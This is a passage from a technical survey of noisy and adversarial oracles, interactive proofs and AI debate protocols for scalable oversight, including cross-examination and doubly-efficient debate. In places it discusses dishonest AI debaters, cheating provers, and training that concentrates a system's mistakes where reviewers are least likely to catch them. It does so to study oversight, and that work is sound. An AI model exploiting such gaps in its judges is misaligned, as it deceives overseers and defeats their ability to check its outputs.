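and this bound shrinks exponentially as k grows. If each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 22% of the time with three repetitions, 10% with nine and 5% with 15. The bound is loose for small k, since it gives 30% for 15 repetitions, but for 101 it already guarantees an error below one in 3,000.

An overseer who asks many different questions needs to repeat each one more often, because one wrong majority can make the verdict wrong. For d questions and a total risk of δ, each majority may fail with probability at most δ/d. Repeating each question a number of times proportional to log(d/δ) is enough, according to *Rounds vs. Queries Tradeoff in Noisy Computation* (Goyal and Saks, 2010). In the review of caffeine studies, with 400 possible flaws, 30% error per answer and a total risk of 5%, the bound gives 113 opinions on each flaw, or 45,200 in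 all.

An overseer can reach some verdicts without these extra queries. Goyal and Saks study noisy decision trees, procedures that determine a property of n hidden bits by asking for one bit at a time and receiving answers with independent errors. They cite a result of Uriel Feige and colleagues that finding out whether most of the bits are 1, or whether an odd number are, takes on the order of n log n queries. Finding out whether any bit is 1 takes only on the order of n.

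Suppose the overseer wants to know whether any of the 400 studies has a clear flaw. Goyal and Saks's procedure asks about every study a few times, drops those that got mostly "no" answers, and asks more often about the rest. If the list keeps shrinking fast, the extra questions about each remaining study add little to the total, and an empty list means "no". If the list stops shrinking, some of the remaining studies almost certainly have flaws. No such shortcut exists for deciding whether the number of flawed studies is odd, because a mistake about any one study reverses the answer.

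The saving also depends on choosing later questions based on earlier answers. If the overseer has to send all the questions at once, the number needed is again on the order of n log n.

Goyal and Saks call the assumption that errors are independent and equally likely unrealistic, partly because it allows artificial procedures that use the errors as a source of random bits. They therefore also consider an adversary who sees everything and can cancel any error but can't add one. Majority voting and their procedure for checking whether any bit is 1 both still work against this adversary. Majority voting does so because it never does worse when there are fewer errors.

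### Errors fixed for each question

If an oracle has a fixed answer to every question and 30% of these answers are wrong, asking the same question 15 times produces the same answer 15 times, and the error rate stays at 30%. An AI system that learned a misconception from its training data may word its answer differently each time and still repeat the misconception.

Many oracles make errors of both kinds. Suppose an oracle always answers 20% of questions wrong, and each answer to the other questions has an independent 12.5% chance of being wrong. A single answer is wrong 30% of the time, but repetition can't bring the error below 20%. The overseer can estimate the independent part by asking each question twice and measuring how often the answers differ. They would differ 42% of the time if all the errors were independent, but with this oracle they differ 17.5% of the time. This test can't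 detect the fixed errors, because the oracle gives the same wrong answer both times.

To get around a fixed error, the overseer has to ask something else. For arithmetic, this can be done systematically. Suppose an oracle multiplies numbers modulo 101, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by 101, and is wrong about 5% of all pairs. The overseer wants 23 × 45 and fears that this pair is among them. It splits each number at random into two parts whose sum has the right remainder, say 23 into 60 and 64, and 45 into 12 and 33. It then asks for the four products of a part of one number with a part of the other:

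- 60 × 12 gives 13
- 60 × 33 gives 61
- 64 × 12 gives 61
- 64 × 33 gives 92

The products add up to 227, which leaves a remainder of 25, the right answer. Each of the four questions, taken alone, is a uniformly random pair, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 20%, whichever product the overseer wanted. Each new random split gives an independent chance of error, so the overseer can again reduce the error by taking a majority vote over several splits.

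The method depends on an algebraic relation between the answer to one question and the answers to random others. Questions that call for human judgment, such as whether a study is clearly flawed, have no such relation.

### Errors placed by an opponent

An opponent who may falsify only a few answers does limited damage. In the example of the seven programs, three questions to a halting oracle were enough, but a single false answer could lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose the overseer knows that at most one answer will be false. It can ask each question twice and accept the answer if both replies agree, since the opponent can't have falsified both. If they differ, one of them is the false answer, so the overseer can ask a third time and trust that reply and every later one. This takes at most seven questions, compared with up to 15 if the overseer asked about each program separately with the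 same precaution.

The overseer is much worse off if the limit on wrong answers applies to all possible questions instead of only the ones it asks. There are about 10^30 questions of 100 bits, so an opponent who may falsify the answers to one in a million of them can falsify 10^24 answers, far more than any overseer will see. The overseer needs a limit on wrong answers to its own questions, as in an ε-robust computation, whose output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of its oracle answers are wrong. In the noisy oracle model of Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz, the noise also comes from an opponent, not from chance.

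### Wrong answers and missing answers

Computability theorists have studied oracles that are wrong on a vanishing share of questions. If we number the questions, a set of them has density 0 when the fraction of the first n questions that are in the set tends to zero as n grows. For example, the powers of two have density 0, and only 20 of them are below a million.

*Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability* (Jockusch and Schupp, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of algorithm that are almost right. Both may fail on a set of inputs of density 0. A generic algorithm fails only by not answering, and a coarse algorithm only by answering incorrectly.

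An undecidable problem can be easy in both senses. The Post Correspondence Problem takes a list of pairs of words and asks whether some sequence of the pairs, with repeats allowed, spells the same text from the first words as from the second. For example, the pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b), taken in order, spell "abb" both ways. Any solution must start with a pair in which one word is the beginning of the other. The generic algorithm answers "no" if the list has no such pair and otherwise gives no answer. If the list has at most 20 pairs and the words have at most 20 letters, the algorithm fails to answer on fewer than one input in 1,000, and this share tends to zero as the limits grow. Answering "no" on those inputs too turns it into a coarse algorithm.

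An overseer who tested such a program on random inputs would find it almost perfect, even though the program cannot recognise a solvable list. Accuracy on typical questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can answer hard ones.

Dzhafarov and Igusa (2014), in *Notions of Robust Information Coding*, extend both ideas to oracles.

- B is coarsely reducible to A if one oracle machine works with every oracle that differs from A only on a set of density 0. With each of them, the machine must answer every question about B and be wrong only on a set of density 0.
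- B is generically reducible to A if one oracle machine works with every oracle that gives only true answers about A but may stay silent on a set of density 0. The machine must never be wrong about B, and may itself stay silent only on a set of density 0. With a full oracle for A, it must answer every question.

The machine can't tell whether a silent oracle will eventually answer, so it has to go on with other questions while it waits. Even so, missing answers are easier to handle than wrong ones when there are only finitely many of either. Dzhafarov and Igusa prove that any problem that can be reduced to a set A despite finitely many wrong answers can also be reduced to A despite finitely many missing ones, and that the converse fails. When the affected questions form a set of density 0, they find that neither coarse reducibility (which allows wrong answers) nor generic reducibility (which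 allows missing ones) implies the other.

### Protecting information by repeating it

Storing each bit in many places protects an oracle's information against missing answers. Jockusch and Schupp store bit 0 at all odd numbers, bit 1 at the numbers divisible by 2 but not by 4, bit 2 at those divisible by 4 but not by 8, and so on. Each bit occupies a fixed share of all the numbers, so if the missing answers have density 0, they can't include every copy of a bit. The overseer asks about all the copies in parallel and trusts the first reply.

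If answers may be wrong, the overseer needs a majority of several replies. *Coarse Reducibility and Algorithmic Randomness* (Hirschfeldt, Jockusch and colleagues, 2018) uses blocks of growing length for this. Bit n is repeated in every place from n! to (n + 1)! − 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Bit 5, for example, fills the 600 places from 120 to 719. To reverse its majority, an opponent must falsify about 300 of the first 720 answers, or 42%. For later bits, this share approaches one half. Errors of density 0 can therefore reverse only finitely many bits, and a finite table can correct those.

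The overseer doesn't know which bits need correcting, and no code can remove this uncertainty. Suppose one machine could recover every bit of A from every oracle with errors of density 0. Any finite list of answers, however wrong, could be the beginning of such an oracle, so the machine would have to be right whenever it stopped. As with an oracle that may lie about everything, an ordinary program could then replace the machine, and A would be computable. Hirschfeldt and colleagues get as close as possible by repeating every bit in infinitely many blocks. The overseer then obtains an infinite sequence of versions of A, all but finitely many of them correct in every bit, but can't tell which wrong version is the last.

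Without deliberate repetition, much smaller shares of error can stop an oracle from solving a problem. Hirschfeldt and colleagues prove that if A is weakly 2-random and a problem B can be computed from A despite any errors of density 0, then B is computable. Weak 2-randomness means that A belongs to no probability-zero set in a certain class of describable sets, and an oracle made by tossing coins has this property with probability one. So for each noncomputable problem that such an oracle solves, including reproducing its own answers, some vanishing share of errors would stop it from doing so.

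These errors depend on the problem. No set of errors of density 0 makes a random oracle computable, because no program can match a random oracle on almost all questions. The theorem can fail under the weaker condition of 1-randomness. Some 1-random oracles can still solve a noncomputable semi-decidable problem after any set of errors of density 0, although any such problem must be K-trivial, meaning its answers are about as compressible as a string of zeros.

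### An ally and an opponent

*Lawvere-Tierney Topologies for Computability Theorists* (Kihara, 2021) describes a model of oracle queries as a game with three players. Arthur, who can do only what a program can do, asks a question. For each question, the oracle allows certain sets of answers. Arthur's ally Nimue picks one of these sets, and his opponent Merlin picks an answer from it. Nimue and Merlin know everything, but Arthur sees only the answer Merlin picked. He may ask as many questions as he likes before he declares a verdict. The oracle solves a problem if Arthur and Nimue have a strategy that produces a correct verdict whatever Merlin does.

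Abou Samra and Madore (2026) introduce the subject with a riddle in *An order-reversing embedding of Turing degrees into Arthur–Nimue–Merlin degrees*. Merlin must answer Arthur's yes-or-no questions truthfully, but he gives each answer as a program that halts if and only if the answer is yes. Arthur can still learn the answer by asking both the question and its negation, then running the two programs in parallel until one halts. In a harder version, Merlin gives each answer as two programs. If the answer is yes, either both halt or neither does. If the answer is no, exactly one halts. Abou Samra and Madore prove that no strategy guarantees Arthur an answer to every question in this version.

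The model makes it possible to compare different limits on the opponent. Suppose each answer is one of three options, and Nimue can strike out one before Merlin chooses. If Arthur asks once and always reaches the right verdict, at least two of the three options must lead to it. Arthur could therefore have found the verdict without the oracle, by working out the verdict for each option himself and waiting until two agreed. Kihara's results show that oracles where Nimue can strike out fewer than half of a fixed number of options never help with a problem that has only one right answer. They can help when several answers are acceptable, as in the program-labelling task that an oracle for consistent arithmetic could solve.

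Now suppose that Nimue names a number and Merlin may replace it with any larger one. This oracle solves the halting problem, because Arthur needs only an upper bound on the number of steps the program takes to halt. Nimue names the exact number, or 0 if the program never halts, and a larger number from Merlin only makes Arthur run the program for longer. Kihara cites a theorem of Jaap van Oosten that this oracle solves exactly the hyperarithmetical problems, which include the whole sequence of jumps and more.

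Kihara also lets Nimue choose any set that contains more than some fixed share of all numbers, and Merlin picks a number from that set. If this share is at least one half, the oracle again solves exactly the hyperarithmetical problems. If Nimue may choose sets that contain exactly half the numbers, she can tell Arthur anything by choosing the even numbers for "yes" and the odd numbers for "no".

An ordinary oracle is the case in which each question has one allowed set containing one answer, so neither Nimue nor Merlin has a choice. The Turing degrees keep their order inside the larger system of Arthur–Nimue–Merlin degrees. Abou Samra and Madore found a second copy of the Turing degrees there, in reverse order. For each ordinary oracle A, they define an oracle through which Nimue can send Arthur any bit she likes, but Merlin delivers it as a program that outputs the bit when run with oracle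 A. If A is computable, Arthur runs the program and learns everything Nimue knows. The harder A is to compute, the harder the message is to read and the less useful the oracle is.

They also prove that, unless A is computable, none of these reversed degrees is above or below any noncomputable Turing degree. So for any noncomputable A, however weak, even an ally who knows everything can't help Arthur decide a single noncomputable problem if reading her messages requires an oracle for A. The result concerns problems without a time limit, but it separates two conditions that the oracle model usually treats as one: that the stronger party knows the answer and that the weaker party can read it.

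### Systematic errors in human judgment

When the oracle is human judgment, its errors are partly random and partly systematic. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) represents a person's answer to a question as a probability distribution. Sampling more answers removes the random variation, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, the machine M that consults them has to reach its verdict through other questions.

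M can't do this without some assumption about the errors. UK AISI proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. In the debate protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and rewrite the human answer to any question in it. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives errors on any such set.

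Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. He can then defeat any argument that depends on a single human judgment. If Alice can instead cite 21 judgments that all support her, and a majority is enough, Bob can reverse ten of them and Alice still wins 11 to 10. But with a million possible questions, Bob could rewrite 10,000 answers, including all 21 that Alice cites. As with the factorial blocks, the support has to cover more than a fraction ε of all questions, and few real arguments have that much support.

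The researcher Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment by replacing the human with a halting oracle. If the debate is about whether one particular program halts, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can rewrite every answer that matters. Alice could then win only by proving her claim without the oracle. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. One reply suggested having larger and more expert teams check some of the answers. It also suggested raising ε until the protocol stopped being useful and then lowering it slightly, which would base ε on the protocol's usefulness rather than on how often people are wrong.

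The choice of μ matters as much as the size of ε. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters may ask very different questions, most of which could fall within that 1%. Developers can watch the debaters to learn which questions they ask, but any assumption about people's error rate on those questions still needs evidence, and an error rate measured on ordinary questions provides little.

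Bob's set of disputed questions is also far too large to write down, so UK AISI's protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate reaches a human judgment, the protocol queries Cliff on whether to reject it, then resets him to his saved state so that he can't adapt his answers to the debate. It also queries him on questions drawn at random from μ, to check that he doesn't reject too many. This keeps Bob's choices consistent, but Cliff has to have worked out in advance which judgments to dispute, which UK AISI acknowledges could be very hard.

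A low error rate may be enough where single mistakes do little harm. UK AISI's sketch of a safety argument based on debate considers AI research inside a company. It covers only questions on which people should have less systematic bias, and leaves out value judgments. Each paper the system produces gets an additional check, in which several debates must all find it acceptable. If the debates err independently, a bad paper is much less likely to pass, but if people share a bias in the paper's favour, every debate may make the same mistake.

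There is little evidence on how large such biases are in this setting. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely studied cognitive biases in scalable oversight. It also describes a "dependency trap", in which people want AI systems to help where human judgment is unreliable but need human judgment to know whether the systems are reliable there.

Training can also leave an AI system with errors close to those an opponent would choose. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes, and reviewers catch 90% of one half and 10% of the other. If training removes the 50 mistakes they catch, five from the first half and 45 from the second remain. At the same rates, the reviewers would catch only nine of the remaining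 50, or 18%, although they are no worse at their work and the system never tried to deceive them. The paper adds that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's, which would weaken a majority vote among copies of a model.

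## Two competing oracles, one of them truthful

An interactive proof lets a weak overseer check a single prover that may lie about everything. Without an oracle, such proofs cover all of PSPACE, but they cover less when the statement depends on human judgment. Adding a second prover that argues the opposite case can restore the lost coverage, as long as one of the two argues well enough for the truth.

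### Why one prover is not enough

The proof that IP equals PSPACE turns logical formulas into polynomials. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The polynomial can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1, such as x = 17.

Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four ways to assign true or false to x and y. The polynomial is f(x, y) = x + y − xy, and the verifier does all arithmetic modulo 101.

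1. The prover sends g(x) = x + 1, which should equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) is 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 17. Since g(17) is 18, the prover must now show that f(17, 0) + f(17, 1) is 18.
3. The prover sends h(y) = 17 − 16y, which should equal f(17, y). The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) is 18.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and works out f(17, 5) itself. It gets 38, which is also the value of h(5), and accepts.

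A prover that claimed four choices instead of three would have to send a different line in step 1, such as 2x + 1. Two different lines agree on at most one of the 101 numbers, so the claim about 17 would almost certainly be false too, and so would the value that the verifier checks in step 4. The verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/101, and a larger prime lowers this probability. The full proof handles "for every" and "there is" in a similar way, with extra steps that keep the polynomials small.

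Now let f(x, y) be 1 if a person would call a study with features x and y flawed. Step 4 then requires the value of f(17, 5), which no person can judge. With two features, the verifier could calculate a suitable number from the person's answers about the four real cases, but with 40 features there are about a trillion real cases, and the number depends on all of them.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that for almost every oracle no other protocol gets around this. If coin tosses decide all of oracle A's answers, then with probability one IP^A is smaller than PSPACE^A. The test problem is whether A answers "yes" to an odd number of the 2^n questions of n bits. A machine with polynomial memory can go through all the questions and track whether the count is odd, but a verifier can ask only a small fraction of them. If it asks at most 40³ = 64,000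 questions when n is 40, its chance of asking any particular one is on average below one in 17 million.

Suppose we reverse A's answer to a question that the verifier rarely asks. An odd count becomes even, but a prover that sends the same messages as before will nearly always get the same verdict, so the verifier is wrong about one of the two oracles. Chang and colleagues conclude that, for large n, each verifier fails on at least a third of all oracles, and that its chance of being right at every length is zero. They also show that, for almost every oracle, there are claims of the form "no such example exists" that have no interactive proof. An honest AI system might then be unable to convince an overseer that none of a huge number of cases is flawed.

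The theorem doesn't prove that single-prover methods fail with people, because people's judgments are not random and IP and PSPACE remain equal for some oracles. But a verifier can only query people's judgment, as it can only query a random oracle, and can't write that judgment down as a formula. This is the reason for Irving and Simon Marshall's relativisation heuristic, under which an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

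The heuristic has limits. Nobody has defined exactly what a non-relativising result is, and someone may find a safety application for one. That would be welcome, because non-relativising techniques are often stronger. The heuristic also doesn't apply where a program can do the checking, as with formal proofs. Relativising is not enough to make a protocol adequate, because giving everyone the same oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the AI systems. Finally, the heuristic does not rule out protocols with one prover in special cases. Chen and colleagues construct some for computations that tolerate a few wrong answers and for oracles with algebraic structure.

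### Replacing the coin with an opponent

Chang and colleagues describe a single-prover protocol that works with every oracle but is far too weak to use. Suppose the prover claims that a machine accepts after 2^20 steps, about a million. It states the machine's tape, state and head position at the halfway point. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one half of the computation, and the prover states the midpoint of that half. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, which the verifier checks itself, querying the oracle if the step requires it. Whenever the claim being checked is false, at least one half is wrong, but the coin may choose the other. In the worst case, the verifier finds the error with a probability of only about one in a million.

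An opponent that knows where the error is can choose the half, so no coin is needed. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990; first presented in 1988) studies a verifier that gets this kind of help from several oracles with unlimited computing power. At least one is truthful and at least one may cheat, but the verifier doesn't know which is which. The paper compares this to a court in which two lawyers know every detail of a case and the judge has little time to learn them.

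For a problem in NP, the verifier asks both oracles for a witness. The answer is yes if either sends a valid one. Otherwise it is no, because the truthful oracle would have sent a valid witness if one existed. This would help an overseer who asks an AI system for security flaws in a program and can't tell whether a report of no flaws is true. If the overseer asks two systems, and one of them is truthful and can find any flaw that exists, the overseer can conclude that the program has no flaws when neither system produces an input that triggers one.

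For harder problems, the oracles play a game. Any problem in PSPACE can be restated as the question of which player, white or black, can force a win in a game of limited length.

1. The verifier asks both oracles who wins, and accepts their answer if they agree.
2. If they disagree, it asks the oracle that backs white for a move, makes that move on the board, and asks the oracle that backs black for a reply.
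3. The two continue until one fails to give a legal move or the game ends. The verifier accepts the answer of the oracle that won.

The truthful oracle backs the side that can force a win and always finds the right move, so it wins. The verifier only has to know the rules. With n oracles, the verifier can choose two that disagree, let them play, discard the loser, and repeat until the remaining oracles agree.

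This method fails if the verifier can't tell which oracle sent which answer, because a cheater could back the right side and then discredit it with bad moves. Following up every suggested move would take exponential time. Feige and colleagues instead keep a table of positions with at most n rows and n columns. In each round, any oracle that wants to move picks a column and makes a move in each of its positions, and the results form one row of the next table. If some column contains only positions that the player to move can win, the truthful oracle picks it and makes the winning moves, so its row contains only positions that the next player will lose. Any column a cheater picks in the next round includes a position from that row. The positions reached from that row therefore fill a column of the following table, and the player to move can again win all of them. The truthful oracle moves only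 when such a column exists, so the player to move must be winning if all the oracles move and losing if none does.

The method also works with a single truthful oracle when an adversary corrupts most of its answers in transit. The verifier repeats each question until it has almost certainly received at least one true answer, then treats each reply as if it came from a different oracle. The verifier needs no randomness and always reaches a verdict.

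Feige and colleagues also proved that if the cheater sees the truthful oracle's message before it sends its own, even a verifier that tosses secret coins can't decide anything outside PSPACE. The exchange is then a game with polynomially many moves, in which one side tries to raise the probability that the verifier accepts and the other tries to lower it. A machine with polynomial memory can work out the result by trying all the moves in turn.

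The bound depends on the order of the messages. Suppose the cheater must send a bit first, and the verifier accepts exactly when the two oracles' bits differ. If the cheater sends 1, the truthful oracle sends 0 when the right verdict is "accept" and 1 when it is "reject". The verifier could decide any problem this way, but if the truthful oracle had to go first, the cheater would control the verdict.

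### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using such a contest to train AI systems. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The contest is zero-sum, so each system gains only at the other's expense.

One of the paper's examples is where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob replies that Bali is better. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

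In their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program. If neither debater makes a statement, the judge can decide only problems in P. If Alice makes one statement, it can serve as a witness, which extends the judge's reach to NP. Each further statement adds one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and debates whose length grows polynomially with the length of the question reach PSPACE. The proof is short because every problem in PSPACE has the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z…", ending in a condition that is easy to check. Alice chooses the values after "there is", Bob chooses those after "for every", and the judge checks the condition.

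Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. In each round, she must say how many primes are in each half of the disputed range, and Bob picks a half where she is wrong.

| Disputed range | Primes in it | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13 to 16 |
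| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge adds up Alice's claims in each round and then checks whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. Counting the primes up to 2^300 would take only 300 rounds.

Debate still equals PSPACE when the judge and debaters all have access to an oracle, because the judge checks only the moves the debaters actually made. The debate for counting primes also works for counting how many of the 2^n questions get a yes from oracle A, and so for determining whether that number is odd. For almost every oracle, no single prover can convince a verifier of this, but with two debaters the judge needs to ask the oracle only one question.

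The idea is older than AI safety. Li and colleagues trace it to work on alternating Turing machines, which switch between "there is" and "for every" conditions as they run. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The debaters would need enormous computing power. Irving and colleagues say the best known method of counting the primes up to 2^n takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is more than 10^45 for n = 300. Bob would need the count to know which half to dispute.

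### Cross-examination

Debate can't go beyond PSPACE if everything the debaters discuss has to fit into the transcript. The same limit causes trouble in practice. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues held debates between people about physics puzzles. In one about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. The displacement of the ice does increase, but the total displacement of ice and air doesn't, and the debater could switch between these two meanings of "displacement" depending on which part of the argument came under attack.

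Cross-examination prevents this by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what was said later, so it can't adapt its answer. If it defines "the iceberg" as only the ice, the honest debater can point out that the water need not spill over. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

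The theoretical gain is from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose Alice claims that certain types of tile can cover a floor 2^100 tiles long and wide, with all edges matching. The floor is too large for anyone to write down, so Bob asks one copy of Alice which tile lies in a certain place, and asks another copy about the place next to it. If the edges don't match, he shows the judge the two answers. A truthful Alice has one valid floor in mind, and all her copies answer from it. If no valid floor exists, any floor the copies describe has a mismatch somewhere, and a Bob with unlimited computing power can find it.

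Provers that can't communicate with each other also reach NEXP without competing, but they need an algebraic encoding for random checks, and that encoding fails with a human-judgment oracle. Cross-examination doesn't need the encoding because Bob points directly to the error.

| Method | Problems it covers without an oracle | Same result with every oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| One prover sends a witness | NP | Yes |
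| One prover answers random challenges | PSPACE | No |
| Several provers that can't communicate answer random challenges | NEXP | No |
| Two provers debate | PSPACE | Yes |
| Two provers debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Yes |

With pointers into arbitrarily large texts, competing provers can reach still further.

Barnes and colleagues worry that training with cross-examination could be unstable. A debater does best if its answers agree with those of its own copies but surprise its opponent, which is a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They think this game has no equilibrium.

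### Debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. All parties start with a machine M that consults the human-judgment oracle, and Alice claims that M outputs yes.

1. Alice writes out every step of M's computation, including her predictions of what people would answer.
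2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The overseer reads only those steps and checks the disputed one, by asking a person if it is a human judgment.

If Alice's claim is true, she can write the correct transcript, and any step Bob names will pass. If it is false, her transcript must contain an error, and Bob can find one by running M himself. In the review of caffeine studies, Alice would make 400 judgments about possible flaws, and a person would make only the one that Bob disputes. If M takes T steps, each debater does work roughly proportional to T log T, so refuting a lie takes hardly more work than running M.

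This protocol counts as cross-examination because Alice commits to a transcript that the overseer doesn't read in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination. Alice states M's entire memory at the midpoint of the computation, Bob picks a half, and they repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left. The overseer must read about log T of these memory snapshots, but still asks people only a constant number of questions.

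People judge debates only during training. Afterwards, Alice and Bob still debate every task a user gives the system, but without a human judge, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

### Judges who disagree

People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers yes with some probability. For each judgment, Alice must then state what share of people would say yes. If she says 75% for some flaw, the transcript should record a yes with 75% probability, and neither debater should be able to influence the result.

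They therefore generate a random number together. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The result is uniformly random if at least one of the numbers is, because neither copy knows the other's number. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.17, which is below 0.75, so Alice records a yes. If Bob thinks that 75% is wrong, he stops the debate. The overseer then collects opinions from many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

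Small errors in Alice's percentages could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that if every percentage is off by at most δ, the probability that M outputs yes changes by at most Kδ. If M adopts one randomly chosen human judgment, K is 1. If M takes a majority vote over T closely divided judgments, K is about 0.8√T. The number of opinions the overseer needs grows in proportion to K², which for the majority vote is proportional to T, so debate saves nothing there.

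The theorem shows that the number of opinions doesn't grow with T, but that number can be large even when K is small. With K equal to 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the overseer would need about 20 million opinions on the disputed judgment. The right side would then win with probability at least 60%, which the overseer could raise by repeating the debate. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

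### How much the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict. The problem is now to find the output of a fixed circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads this number, the gate's value and its two inputs, which takes at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates. A circuit of 2^20 gates, about a million, therefore takes at most 23 bits.

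The debaters could also trace a path from the output back to a single input, taking turns choosing which way to go at each gate. The judge would then read one bit per level of the circuit, plus one for the input. If the circuit with 2^20 gates has 1,024 levels, the judge would read 1,025 bits instead of 23.

No protocol can let the judge read far fewer than 23 bits if the output depends on a million input bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, and decides after each one where to look next, can look at no more than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible runs. If the output depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so ℓ must be at least log n. A judge who may toss coins and be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits.

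The debaters can apply the same method to the judge's work. They first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the computation that the judge would carry out on the transcript, and Bob points to one gate in it. For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge has to read therefore grows only logarithmically with the input length n. Proving that debates on some problem in NP need at least log n + 6 bits would show that the problem requires circuits with at least 8n gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the best known lower bound on circuit size for a problem in NP at about 5n gates, so proving that the judge must read that many bits may be very hard.

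The 23 bits measure how much the judge reads and don't include any human judgments. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when that power is limited or when some steps are questions about human values. Because the verdict depends on so few bits, misreading one of them can reverse it.

### Choosing the better of two models

Competing provers can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a researcher who wants to know which of two AI models more accurately predicts how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may require making the proteins and imaging them. If the researcher will accept a model whose error rate is up to one percentage point higher than the other's, random testing takes on the order of 10,000 experiments.

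With two provers, one of them honest, a single experiment is enough. The researcher picks the test cases and asks both provers for all the results. If the provers disagree about any cases, the researcher runs the experiment for one of those cases and accepts every result from the prover that was right.

Choosing correctly between two models that are both almost always right is harder, because random test cases may include none on which they differ. Canetti and colleagues let the provers find these cases. To check that the provers present a fair sample, the researcher needs certain totals, such as how many of the 2^d possible inputs the models disagree on. One prover states the total for all the inputs and for each half of them, the other picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this on the disputed half for d rounds, as in the debate about primes. The researcher still needs only one experiment,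 and almost certainly picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, with ε as small as desired. With a single prover, the researcher would have to check almost all the possible inputs.

The researcher's work grows only polynomially with d, but in general the provers' work grows exponentially. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about hard problems, this exponential growth is unavoidable for a protocol that works for all models, even if the provers can inspect the models' code. The provers can be efficient in special cases, such as when each model's output depends on only a few known input bits.

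### One truthful and capable prover

All these results require that one prover argues for the truth. In the game protocol, the verifier accepts any answer that both oracles give, so if they share a mistake or prefer the same lie, it accepts a wrong answer without playing the game. In the protein example, the researcher accepts all of one prover's results because that prover was right about a single case. This is safe if that prover is honest and makes no mistakes, but if both provers make occasional mistakes, the experiment shows only which one was right in that case.

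Training is supposed to make truthfulness the best strategy. Irving and colleagues don't instruct either debater to lie, and both may give the same answer. They rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. For doubly-efficient debate, there is a theorem that the honest strategy is more likely to win than to lose against any opponent. A system that learned to play the game perfectly would gain nothing by defending a false answer against a truthful opponent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training produces such a system.

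Canetti and colleagues prove their results assuming one prover is honest, but they expect the results to often hold when the provers merely have opposing interests. They mention a related protocol, already in commercial use, that gives competing provers a financial incentive to be truthful. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. They argue that it doesn't matter how judges decide when both debaters lie, because honesty remains the best strategy. But those decisions may matter during training, because a judge who only distinguishes complete honesty from dishonesty doesn't reward a debater for becoming somewhat more honest.

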